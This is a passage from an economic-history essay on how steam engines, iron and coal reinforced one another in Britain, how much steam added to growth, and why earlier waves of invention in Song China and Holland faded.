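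By 1722 the Coalbrookdale works was casting whole engine cylinders from iron, which were cheaper than brass ones and could be larger. In the early 1740s it installed its own Newcomen engine, as Technics History recounts. Furnaces usually shut from May to October, when streams ran too low to drive the bellows. The engine pumped water back upstream so that the furnace could run all summer, which could have raised its yearly output by up to half.

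Other ironmasters, however, took about forty years to follow Darby. Technics History finds no key invention in those years that would explain why they eventually did. Cheap Swedish and Russian iron had kept British prices low, and investment picked up only after Sweden restricted its output in 1747. By the 1790s charcoal furnaces smelted only a tenth of British iron. The loop between coal, iron and steam therefore existed at one works for decades before it mattered to the industry, and Sweden's restriction helped it spread.

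Two later changes strengthened the loop. Coke can bear more weight than charcoal without crumbling, so ironmasters could build taller furnaces, which needed the stronger blast that an engine could give. In the 1780s, puddling let workers make wrought iron in bulk by stirring molten iron in a furnace that kept it apart from the coal. Builders of high-pressure engines needed this iron for their boilers.

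Prices from 1841 suggest that cheaper iron could have lowered the cost of power only slightly. Benjamin Hick, an engine builder in Bolton, charged £1,200 for a 40-horsepower low-pressure engine and boiler, which Nuvolari converts into £4.05 per horsepower a year for interest and wear. Burning 14 lb of coal per horsepower an hour for 3,800 hours a year would have cost about £8.30 per horsepower, assuming a coal price of 7 shillings a ton. The machine therefore made up about a third of the combined cost of machine and fuel. Even if its whole price had gone on iron and ironworking, a 10% fall in their cost would have made power only about 3% cheaper. Power was just one of the ironworks' costs, so the resulting fall in the cost of making iron would have been smaller still.

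The loop was therefore weak when measured by cost alone. Better metalwork improved steam engines more by making new designs possible, such as a steam-tight cylinder or a boiler that could hold several times atmospheric pressure.

### Tools that make better tools

Around 1800 Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, built lathes that could do many jobs, whereas Wilkinson's boring mill did only one. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, which workers had usually held by hand. Maudslay clamped the tool in a sliding rest and used a long screw to move the rest at a steady rate. The accuracy of the work now depended more on the machine than on the worker's hand, and an accurate lathe could cut the screw for the next lathe.

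Machine tools could not have improved if each one could only make parts as accurate as its own. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a way of making metal surfaces flatter than any the maker already had. If a worker scrapes two plates until they match, one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but if three plates each match both of the others, all three must be flat. Toolmakers could then use the plates to check the beds of new machines. In 1841 Whitworth also proposed a standard screw thread, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another.

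Toolmakers used better tools to improve their machines, which is about as pure a feedback loop as any in the history of technology. But nobody has a good estimate of how strong the loop was, and the toolmakers' skill, patience and growing number of customers also contributed to the improvements.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained how such improvements spread between American industries in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Guns, sewing machines and bicycles are very different products, but their makers all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". A specialist toolmaker who solved a problem for a gun factory could sell the solution to a sewing-machine factory, and later to makers of bicycles and cars, so each industry didn't have to solve it again.

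The same process helped steam when cannon-boring methods reached engine cylinders. Much of the improvement in steam engines therefore came from outside the steam loop, as a spillover from work for customers who wanted something else. Inventors' willingness to license their work probably also helped. According to work by the historian Christine MacLeod, cited by Nuvolari, users did most of the inventing in most kinds of production machinery and guarded the results with secrecy or patents. In machine tools and steam engines, the makers did most of the inventing and seem to have licensed their inventions more freely.

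### What high pressure adds

Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. High pressure saves fuel mainly because it gives steam room to expand.

Steam does more work if the valve shuts early in the stroke and the steam is left to expand. If a full cylinder of steam at one atmosphere does 1 unit of work, steam let in at four atmospheres for only the first quarter of the stroke does 4 × ¼ = 1 unit in that quarter. The valve then shuts, and the trapped steam keeps pushing the piston as it expands and its pressure falls to about one atmosphere. This adds the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 units. The total is about 2.4 units from roughly the same weight of steam, and steam at the higher pressure takes only slightly more heat to make. A real engine gains less, because some of the steam condenses on the cylinder walls.

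Watt patented the use of expansion in 1782, but he gained little from it because steam that starts at one atmosphere soon becomes too weak to do much against friction and an imperfect vacuum.

Around 1800 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built small engines that ran at about 25 lb per square inch and released their used steam into the air. Without a condenser they were cheap and compact, but they burned about 25% more coal than Watt's. In 1812 Trevithick combined high pressure, a valve that closed early and Watt's condenser in a pumping engine at Wheal Prosper, a Cornish mine. This became the basic design of the "Cornish engine", which typically ran at about 40 lb per square inch.

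In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on what any such engine could achieve, though engineers took little notice for more than twenty years. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is:

(T₁ − T₀) ÷ T₁

where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 15°C, the limit is 85 ÷ 373, or 23%. One famous Cornish engine, at the Fowey Consols mine, used steam at about 148°C, which raises the limit to 32%.

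The historian Donald Cardwell used these numbers to judge how much high pressure contributed. The limit had risen by about 40%, but in an 1835 trial the Fowey Consols engine reached a duty of 125 million, about four times that of a very good Watt engine. Cardwell concluded that pressure played a fairly minor part and that most of the gain came from many small improvements. This probably gives pressure too little credit, because high pressure not only raised the limit set by Carnot's formula but also helped engines get closer to it by making a long expansion worthwhile.

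Carnot's limit on efficiency became harder to raise as steam pressures increased. Increasing the pressure from atmospheric to 60 lb per square inch above it makes steam about 50°C hotter, but the next 50°C takes about another 140 lb. Crafts reports that the highest pressures in textile mills rose from 60 lb per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. At 200 lb, Carnot's limit is about 39%. An engine that burned 2 lb of coal per horsepower-hour turned about 13% of the coal's energy into work, so a perfect engine at that pressure could have done only three times better, compared with the fifteenfold gain engineers had already achieved since 1769.

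### Cornwall's dear coal

The most efficient steam engines came from Cornwall rather than the coalfields. Cheap coal had encouraged people to buy Newcomen's engine, but Cornwall's copper and tin mines burned expensive coal shipped in from South Wales, which gave people a reason to improve it.

Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, found their first important market in Cornwall, where they put up 49 pumping engines between 1777 and 1801. They charged mine owners a third of what each engine saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. When the patent expired in 1800, the mine owners stopped ordering from them and, no longer owing fees, let their engines deteriorate.

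In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish the performance of their steam engines every month. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected mine manager, to inspect the engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's size, load, coal consumption and duty, along with the name of the engineer in charge. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, and only the inspector had the key.

Duties in the early years were mostly around 20 million. In his 1844 treatise on the engines, William Pole gives an average of 28 million for 1821 and more than 50 million by the time he was writing. A rise from 20 to 50 million in thirty years is growth of about 3% a year. The duty of the best engines rose from 47 million in 1821 to more than 100 million by the time of Pole's treatise. Progress came in three bursts. The first followed the arrival of high pressure in the 1810s, the second came in the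 late 1820s after the engineer Samuel Grose insulated cylinders and pipes to keep in the heat, and the last came around 1840. Average duty declined from the late 1840s.

These averages overstate what an ordinary engine could do. The *Reporter* covered only about half of the county's known pumping engines in 1834 and 13% in 1864, and owners were more likely to report large engines, which tended to be more efficient. But the savings also appear in the mines' accounts. At the Dolcoath mine, the yearly coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, although the mine was running more machines and coal was only a little cheaper. The example comes from Lean's son John, who had an interest in making the reports look useful.

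Expensive coal cannot be the whole explanation. Coal cost even more in London, yet a waterworks there installed one of the first Cornish engines outside Cornwall only in 1838. Although its engineer had studied the engines in Cornwall, the managers still demanded a penalty if the duty fell below 90 million over a year. The duty of Cornish engines also kept rising while coal prices in Cornwall fell.

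### Shared invention and its limits

Nuvolari attributes the improvement in steam engines to Cornish engineers sharing what they learned. He calls this "collective invention", a term Allen coined in a study of ironmasters in north-east England who told each other how their furnaces performed.

Sharing was worthwhile for three reasons. Engineers could not predict from theory how a new design would behave, so their best guide was the record of other engines. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. The engineers were independent consultants who designed engines but did not manufacture them, so a high published duty was good advertising. Many in Cornwall also resented the fees they had paid to Boulton and Watt.

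The patent record fits this account. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were the best in the country. Trevithick did not patent the Wheal Prosper engine, and Grose did not patent his insulation. Arthur Woolf, another leading Cornish engineer, did patent an engine that expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. Most mines waited until the patent ran out in 1818 before buying one.

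The historian Bridget Howard argues that the *Reporter*'s real purpose was to promote Woolf's engine, and that Lean's sons began to publish separately in 1827 because one of them favoured Woolf. But Nuvolari compared the engines that John Lean reported before and after the split and found no major change in their duties. Cornish engineers also largely abandoned Woolf's design after a public trial in 1825, when it only equalled a simpler and cheaper engine.

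The contribution of sharing is harder to determine. The *Reporter* began at almost the same time as high-pressure steam, so the first rise in duty could owe more to Trevithick and Woolf than to publication. Copper mining was also booming, and every new engine was a chance to try a change. Sharing better explains the later gains, which came from many small adjustments that engineers could copy from one another. Pole found it difficult to say who had made which improvement, or when.

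The engines stopped improving partly because further fuel savings cost too much. Steam entering the cylinder at high pressure jolted the piston and the long pump rods violently. A Cornish newspaper complained that all the coal saved above a duty of 70 million cost too much in wear and breakages. The pump rods now limited further gains, and engineers gave up some fuel efficiency to make the machinery last. Mines also burned poorer coal and used more sloping shafts, where the rods rubbed against their supports. As mining declined, mines built fewer new engines, so engineers had fewer chances to try new designs.

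### Did Watt's patent delay high pressure?

Watt took out his patent in 1769, and an Act of Parliament in 1775 extended it to 1800. It described principles rather than a particular machine, so it covered any engine with a separate condenser and, on Watt's reading, any engine in which steam pushed the piston. Boulton and Watt used it to stop competitors. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, and by the 1790s it burned about as little coal as Watt's. But he could not use it to full advantage without a separate condenser, which Watt's patent covered. Parliament did not extend Hornblower's own patent, and after Boulton and Watt won in court against other builders in 1799, Hornblower's customers had to pay the firm royalties.

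Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent seriously harmed innovation in steam engines. Watt disliked high pressure and feared that exploding boilers would discredit steam power, and until 1800 the patent let him obstruct anyone who disagreed. Trevithick's first successful high-pressure engines appeared just as the patent expired.

In a 2011 article on Watt's monopoly, the economists George Selgin and John Turner dispute that his patent delayed the high-pressure engine. They blame the delay on other causes, including the widespread belief that high pressure was too dangerous. They also suggest that the patent may have led to the engine being developed sooner, because it gave Trevithick a reason to look for a design without Watt's condenser.

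Events after 1800 suggest that the patent was only part of the problem. Engineers in Cornwall took more than ten years to develop an efficient high-pressure engine, and most Lancashire mills kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann thought the mill owners had good reason. He calculated that in about 1835 a high-pressure engine would have paid for itself only where coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, and Lancashire's coal was cheaper than that. Crafts also argues that high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s.

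Nuvolari thinks von Tunzelmann set the cost of boilers much too high. In Hick's price list of 1841, a high-pressure engine cost about £0.88 more per horsepower a year than a low-pressure one, but burned 5 lb of coal per horsepower an hour rather than 14. Over a year of 3,800 hours, that saved about 15 tons of coal per horsepower, so the high-pressure engine was worth buying wherever coal cost more than about 1 shilling a ton. Even the poorest coal cost more than that at the mine. By then, habit explained Lancashire's continued use of low-pressure engines better than cheap fuel did. Its engineers knew these engines well and had spent decades improving them, and some refused to believe the fuel efficiency reported from Cornwall.

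### Did saving coal use more of it?

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The Coal Question* (1865) that the whole history of the steam engine "is one of economy". More efficient engines made power cheaper, people found more uses for it, and total coal consumption rose, so he did not think efficiency would make Britain's coal last longer. His example was Scottish ironworks, which cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, while their total coal consumption rose tenfold.

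Whether more efficient engines increase total coal use depends on coal's share of the cost of power and on how much demand for power responds to its price. Suppose engines need 1% less coal for the same work, and coal makes up two-thirds of the cost of power. Power then becomes about 0.67% cheaper. Coal use will rise only if people respond by using over 1% more power, which requires an elasticity of demand above 1.5. That is plausible when engines are spreading to new industries, and less so once everyone who wants an engine has one.

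Total coal use rose. By Crafts's figures, Britain had about 160,000 horsepower of stationary steam engines in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1910, a sixtyfold increase. If coal per horsepower-hour fell from 12.5 lb to 2 lb and engines ran for similar hours, they burned about ten times as much coal in 1910 as in 1830. But population and incomes were also growing, so some of those engines would have been built even if efficiency had not improved. Jevons predicted that coal use would rise, but these figures do not show how much of the increase was caused by efficiency.

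The extra demand for coal did not by itself make coal easier to mine or engines easier to improve. Greater efficiency also weakened the cost loop by making coal a smaller share of the cost of power, as in the invented mine example. With coal at 7 shillings a ton, fuel was about 67% of the combined cost of fuel and machine for Hick's low-pressure engine, but 38% for his high-pressure one.

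## How much did steam add to economic growth, and when?

Between 1760 and 1907, steam power in Britain's mines and factories grew from about 5,000 horsepower to 9.7 million. But a technology that starts small enough can improve and spread for decades and still add little to national output. Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to Britain's growth in each period.

### From cheaper power to national growth

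Crafts set out to explain growth in labour productivity, or output per worker. Steam could raise labour productivity in two ways. Each worker could have more steam power to use, which economists call capital deepening. Steam power could also become cheaper, which counts as growth in total factor productivity because the economy gets the same power from fewer resources.

Take the engines that drove mills and pumps between 1870 and 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Growth accounting weights this by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners, which was about 2.2%:

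0.022 × 3.9% ≈ 0.09 percentage points a year

For the fall in the cost of power, Crafts used social saving, with the engines of 1870 as the older technology. In 1870 a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year, including coal, labour, interest and wear. By 1910 it cost £4.0, after adjusting for inflation. Crafts multiplied the difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in use near the end of the period:

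(£7.9 − £4.0) × 9.659 million ≈ £37.7 million

That was 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over 40 years. This brings the total contribution of stationary engines to about 0.14 points a year.

Like many social savings estimates, this one is probably a little too high. The cost figures also come from a single kind of mill in a district with cheap coal. But the yearly cost of a horsepower fell similarly for American engines, by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s.

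### Little before 1830, most after 1850

Crafts repeated the exercise for railways and steamships. The table shows how much each added to the growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
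| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed little to overall economic growth before 1830. According to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for about a fifteenth of that growth. Its largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, about 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

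Horsepower per worker from stationary steam engines grew at a fairly steady rate, between 3.9% and 5.2% a year in every period from 1760 to 1910. The engines' contribution to national growth rose mainly because their share of national income rose, from 0.1% before 1800 to 2.2% after 1870. The rising totals in the table are therefore not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration in steam, since a technology that grows at a steady rate can speed up the growth of a whole economy by becoming a larger part of it.

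Crafts finds it implausible that British growth slowed in the late nineteenth century because steam ran out of new uses, as some economists have argued. Steam's total contribution to growth fell after 1870 because railways contributed less, while stationary engines and steamships contributed more than before. His 2003 draft made the fall look much steeper because it left out steamships, putting steam's total contribution for 1870–1910 at 0.21 percentage points.

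### Why steam took so long

Early steam engines had to compete with waterwheels. In 1800 Britain had about 120,000 horsepower of water power and 35,000 of steam, and steam did not catch up until 1830. A waterwheel needed no fuel, so a mill owner with a good stream had little reason to switch to steam. In the United States, steam became the cheaper source of power in most places only in the 1850s.

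Low-pressure engines were also expensive to run. In Lancashire a horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870 as mills moved to higher pressures. Cornish engineers were making rapid progress before 1830, but their engines supplied only 5% to 10% of the country's steam power. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year, or about 0.02% of GDP. Even ten times that saving, spread over thirty years, would have added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth.

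Steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock in 1830. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms, shops and offices used hardly any. The industries most closely associated with the industrial revolution (textiles, metals and machine-making) employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, so even fast progress there had a limited effect on the national average.

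Steamships had to carry their own coal, which left little room for paying cargo on long voyages. More efficient engines cut the coal bill and freed space for cargo. In 1870 steamships could operate profitably on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East and California, partly because cheap steel had made their hulls lighter.

Von Tunzelmann's older estimate also suggests that early steam contributed little. He concluded that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had not invented his engine, as Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. This figure measures the social saving of Watt's engine only. Without it, mine owners could have gone on using Newcomen's engine, so the estimate excludes the value of reaching flooded coal in the first place.

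### Railways as a loop of their own

Railways grew out of coal mining. From the seventeenth century, mine owners in north-east England laid wooden waggonways for horses to pull coal along from the pits to the rivers. Iron rails later replaced the wooden ones. In 1804 Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on a tramway that served an ironworks in South Wales, but its weight broke the brittle cast-iron rails, so locomotives needed stronger ones. Collieries were good places to try locomotives because they had cheap fuel and heavy loads to move. The Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened in 1825, was mainly a coal line. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first major railway between cities, followed in 1830.

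Trains burned coal and ran on iron rails, and they carried coal and iron ore to ironworks. Railways could strongly affect the price of coal, since transport often made up more than half of what an inland customer paid. The price of coal had less effect on railways' costs, which also included land, track, wages and interest. If transport is half the delivered price of coal, and coal is a tenth of the cost of running a railway, the loop strength is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, about the same as for pumping engines in coal mines. These shares are invented, but the result would stay small for any plausible share of fuel in a railway's costs.

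Railways could also reinforce their own growth through iron production. Ironworks made rails in rolling mills, which squeezed red-hot metal between heavy rollers. The metal had to pass through before it cooled, and the load on the engine jumped each time a bar entered the rolls. *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, 2001) describes how better steam engines let American ironworks build larger rolling mills. By 1870 some rail mills had 600-horsepower engines. The average American steelworks or rolling mill increased its annual output from 3,000 tons in 1869 to 23,000 in 1899.

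Steel rails, which American mills began to roll commercially in 1867, lasted more than ten times as long as iron ones. They made railways cheaper to maintain, but because finished lines needed far fewer replacements, demand for rails depended more and more on building new track.

Railway building in Britain soon slowed. The main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and by 1855 railway capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP. Railway capital per worker grew by 23% a year from 1830 to 1850, 6% a year from 1850 to 1870, and 0.4% a year after that. Productivity growth on the railways also fell, from 3.5% a year in 1850–1870 to 1.0% afterwards. Trains kept improving, but companies had already built most of the useful lines.

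Historians disagree about how much railways were worth. In the 1960s Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth" in the nineteenth century. Gary Hawke applied the same method to England and Wales and estimated the social saving in 1850 at £9.7 million, or about 1.9% of Britain's GDP.

In *Time is money*, Leunig (2006) argues that such estimates leave out most of what passengers gained. In an earlier version of the paper, he cut Hawke's figure for passengers by two-thirds, partly because third-class travellers would have walked if there were no trains, rather than paid for a coach. But walking is slow, so he added the value of the time that trains saved. This was small at first, but by 1912 it was worth more than 10% of national income, about three times as much as the saving on fares. Together, the savings in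 time and fares came to 14% of national income.

After allowing for journeys that people would not have made without trains, Leunig puts the benefit at 6% of national income. Some of the time saved was leisure, which GDP excludes. Even so, he concludes that railways accounted for about a sixth of the economy's productivity growth between 1843 and 1912, making them considerably more important than they appear from Hawke's early figure.

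### What growth accounting leaves out

Growth accounting does not measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, as Crafts acknowledges. Investors in engines and railways would probably have otherwise put much of their money elsewhere, perhaps into canals, waterwheels or better roads. Fogel therefore thought a new technology should be credited only with making things cheaper to produce, not with capital deepening. On that view, steam's contribution in 1850–1870 falls from 0.41 percentage points a year to 0.21.

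Spillovers could raise the estimate. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg argue that calculations of cost savings miss the main effect of a general-purpose technology, which is to prompt inventions and investments in the industries that use it. These increase demand for the technology and the incentive to improve it.

George Corliss of Providence, Rhode Island, developed an improved steam engine in the late 1840s. In a factory, the load on an engine changed whenever workers started or stopped a machine. If the load on Corliss's engine fell and it began to speed up, a device called a governor closed the steam valve earlier in the stroke, so that the engine received only as much steam as it needed. This saved fuel and kept the speed steady. Users reported spending at least a third less on fuel, although they were supporting Corliss's request to extend his patents and may have overstated the savings. A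 textile manufacturer in Pittsburgh thought that having fewer broken threads saved about as much money as using less fuel. If so, comparing fuel bills alone would have missed about half of the total savings.

Rosenberg and Trajtenberg were most interested in where factories could be built. A water-powered mill had to stand beside a suitable river, often far from workers and customers, while a steam-powered one could be in a city. They compared a list of 257 buyers of Corliss engines, from Corliss's 1869 patent petition, with a census of more than 4,700 water-power sites in the north-eastern United States. Counties with larger populations in 1850 went on to acquire more Corliss engines, but not more watermills.

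Rosenberg and Trajtenberg found that after 1870, the seven counties with at least ten users of Corliss steam engines grew 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year faster than counties with none. Counties with many watermills grew more slowly than average. They suggest that steam let factories gather in cities and share suppliers, skilled workers and customers, which attracted more factories and people.

Engines may have gone to places that were about to grow anyway. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg allowed for each county's earlier population growth. They also repeated the analysis using only the number of engines predicted by a county's characteristics in 1850. The estimated effect stayed about the same but became less certain. A town that was large in 1850 could still have kept growing for reasons unrelated to engines. The list also covers only about a quarter of the horsepower of Corliss-type engines,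 and 200 of the 242 counties had no buyer on it.

More importantly, the study measured population, not productivity. As with European cities near coalfields, growth in one place may partly have come at the expense of another. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also looked for direct evidence that the Corliss engine had prompted improvements in the industries that used it, and found nothing they considered conclusive. They did not measure how much the growth of cities led to better engines. Their study is good evidence that steam changed where Americans worked, but it does not show that the feedback loop existed, though one is plausible.

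### How Crafts replied

Crafts accepts that spillovers may have been important after 1850 and cites the Corliss engine as an example, though the first one in Britain dates from 1861. For the earlier period he relies on von Tunzelmann and Hawke, who found hardly any spillovers. Inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power. Railways had little effect on where British industry settled, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown large with the help of canals. Including spillovers would therefore increase steam's estimated contribution to growth, but mainly after 1850.

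This reply is convincing about timing but less conclusive about the total, because nobody has measured the later spillovers well. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, tried to set an upper limit by crediting steam with all the growth in total factor productivity in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That adds 0.22 percentage points a year. The figure is very generous for these industries, since much of this growth must have had other causes, but it leaves out any benefit to the rest of the economy, including the gains from larger cities.

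### Steam, electricity and computing

The same paper compares steam in Britain with electricity and computing (including software and communications equipment) in the United States. Its figure for steam in 1830–1860 is an earlier estimate that excludes steamships.

| Technology and period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 2% |
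| Steam, 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing, 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing, 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Steam added far fewer percentage points to growth than computing. Even with a generous allowance for spillovers, it would have contributed 0.48 points in 1830–1860, less than computing did before 1990. Crafts therefore thought it strange that economists in the 1980s were disappointed by computers, which were already adding more to growth than steam ever had. Electricity also raised growth sooner after its introduction than steam did, taking about forty years from the first commercial power stations.

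The gap is much narrower when measured as a share of growth. Steam provided 24% of the growth in British GDP per person in 1830–1860, compared with 28% for electricity and 30% for computing before 1990. The British economy was growing slowly by later standards, so a small contribution from steam made up a larger share of its growth.

The three sets of figures are also not fully comparable. The electricity figures include an estimate of spillovers from the redesign of factories. Without those spillovers, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls from 0.98 points to about 0.3. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points to the computing figure. Without it, computing's contribution before the mid-1990s would be roughly level with electricity's but still well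 above steam's.

Later research has changed the estimates for railways more than the overall timing. Leunig's estimate of the value of travel time makes railways more important, but mostly towards the end of the nineteenth century. In 2020 Crafts used newer GDP data to recalculate Britain's total factor productivity growth, and found that it rose from 0.32% a year in 1770–1800 to 0.38% in 1800–1830 and 0.64% in 1830–1860. He left his estimates for steam unchanged. Improvements in steam engines account for only about 0.001 percentage points of the 0.38% in 1800–1830, so nearly all of Britain's early productivity growth must have come from something else.

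## Why did earlier waves of invention die out?

Other societies had long runs of improving technology before Britain did. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) calls these periods "efflorescences" and gives medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and China under the Qing dynasty as examples. In each, population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together, but without producing an industrial economy. If growth could last for generations and still stop, Britain is unusual mainly because its growth continued.

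### Song China's iron and coal

China's iron industry advanced rapidly under the Song dynasty between 960 and 1126. *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China* (Wagner, 2001) describes how ironmasters in this period made the last major improvements to the traditional Chinese blast furnace. One surviving furnace is six metres tall. Water power commonly drove the bellows. Coal and coke began to replace charcoal because wood was scarce, much as in Britain centuries later. The poet Su Shi described city people freezing for lack of firewood, and ironworks that had begun to burn newly discovered coal.

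Radiocarbon dating supports the poem. Trees contain radioactive carbon, which decays after they die, so iron smelted with charcoal should appear roughly as old as the wood. Coal is too old to have any radioactive carbon left. Three cast-iron objects from the Song and the later Yuan dynasty gave dates of 11,540 to 13,840 years ago, which makes sense only if much of their carbon came from coal. Founders probably melted the iron a second time to cast it, so Wagner concludes only that at least one of the two furnaces burned coal.

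The evidence for how much iron China made is weaker. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* gives a common figure of 125,000 tons in 1078, six times the output in 800. But surviving records show only about 3,300 tonnes of quota deliveries to the state. In *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries* (1962), Hartwell assumed that two sets of tax receipts each represented a tenth of output. After filling some gaps, he reached about 75,000 tons, and thought untaxed output might have been just as large. He later settled on 125,000. Wagner finds that total credible but considers the method seriously flawed. The sixfold increase is even less certain, because it also depends on an estimate for 800.

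Large-scale ironmaking continued in northern China after the Jurchen, a people from the north-east, conquered the region in 1126. Archaeologists have found more than 50 twelfth-century smelting sites around one mine in Jurchen territory. Wagner judges in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* that China's iron industry was still the world's largest and most efficient around 1600. The industry seems to have kept producing iron after its furnaces stopped improving. The historian Mark Elvin thought invention in general almost disappeared from later imperial China, although *Was There a "Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point"?* disputes that such a turning point occurred.

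Sulphur may have limited the use of coal in Chinese ironmaking. As little as 0.1% sulphur, picked up from the coal, makes wrought iron almost unusable. Extra limestone in the furnace removes sulphur but raises the melting point of the slag, the molten waste, so the furnace must run hotter, which requires a stronger blast of air. Wagner (2003), in *Chinese blast furnaces from the 10th to the 14th century*, doubts that hand-worked bellows or China's light waterwheels could supply that blast. At Coalbrookdale, forges could use Darby's coke-smelted iron only after a Newcomen engine had increased the works' water power, and Song ironmasters had no such engine. Wagner calls this explanation a guess until someone analyses slag from the Chinese furnaces.

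### The Dutch Golden Age

Holland has much better records, which historians have used to estimate its income year by year. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* quotes Goldstone's calculation that income per person in 1800–07 was only 4.4% above its level in the 1590s, which is growth of about 0.02% a year. According to the same article, the estimates for single years have large margins of error, and ten-year averages are only slightly safer. But even a fairly large error would leave growth far below 1% a year, a rate that would have multiplied income eightfold over the period.

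Historians disagree about how to describe this pattern. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, says that growth in north-western Europe before 1800 came in bursts of a few decades, followed by long stagnation. Broadberry, in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, replies that this mixes up economies where income rises and then falls back with those where it rises and then stays on a plateau until the next rise. He puts Britain and Holland in the second group from the mid-fourteenth century onwards.

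When income falls back after a wave of invention, a war or a growing population may have wiped out the gains. If income levels off instead, people keep most of their gains, but each improvement does too little to bring about the next, as we would expect from a weak feedback loop.

### Knowing how and knowing why

The economic historian Joel Mokyr has an explanation for why these surges faded and Britain's did not. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes propositional knowledge of how nature works, such as the fact that air has weight, from prescriptive knowledge of how to do things, such as instructions for building a pump.

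Mokyr argues that for most of history, scientific knowledge and craft knowledge did little to advance each other. People sometimes made great inventions, such as the mechanical clock in the late Middle Ages and cast iron in fifteenth-century Europe, but these waves of invention soon died out. In the eighteenth century, scientists and craftsmen began to learn from each other regularly, so progress in either kind of knowledge made work on the other more productive.

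Before then, theory could even make technology worse. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth*, gives the example of builders who enlarged ships and bridges by scaling up every part in proportion. Doubling every dimension makes a structure eight times as heavy but its supports only about four times as strong, so large versions often failed. Galileo published the explanation in 1638.

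Another mistaken theory held that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. In practice these pumps failed above about ten metres, because the atmosphere pushes the water up and can't push it any higher. Such failures helped scientists understand atmospheric pressure. Goldstone (2015) argues in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin* that people needed this understanding before they could build engines like Newcomen's.

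Mathematicians and engineers helped each other in work on waterwheels. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians including Antoine Parent and Leonhard Euler tried to work out how wheels could get more power from a stream. They had no complete theory of moving water, and their first predictions were usually wrong, but their disagreements gave engineers specific questions to test. John Smeaton built working models and measured how they performed, a method he later used to improve Newcomen's engine. The historian Terry Reynolds, whom Koschnick cites, contrasts this approach with the older habit of changing a part to see whether the wheel worked better.

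Scientists then used the engineers' results to correct their theories. In the 1760s the French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda did theoretical work that later engineers used to design better water wheels. Traditional wheels captured about 30–40% of the water's energy, while the improved designs captured 60–80%. A wheel that captures 70% can improve by less than half, so the efficiency gains from this exchange had to run out. But the engineers' methods also worked on other machines.

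### Testing the loop on 300,000 titles

To find out whether the waterwheel was typical, Koschnick analysed 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, along with short descriptions of English patents from 1700 onwards. English title pages of the time averaged about 55 words, so they were more like summaries. The test uses only about 3,000 titles in each direction. He drew propositional knowledge from encyclopedias and from books on physics, astronomy, mathematics and chemistry. He drew prescriptive knowledge from patents, technical books, and works on navigation and scientific instruments.

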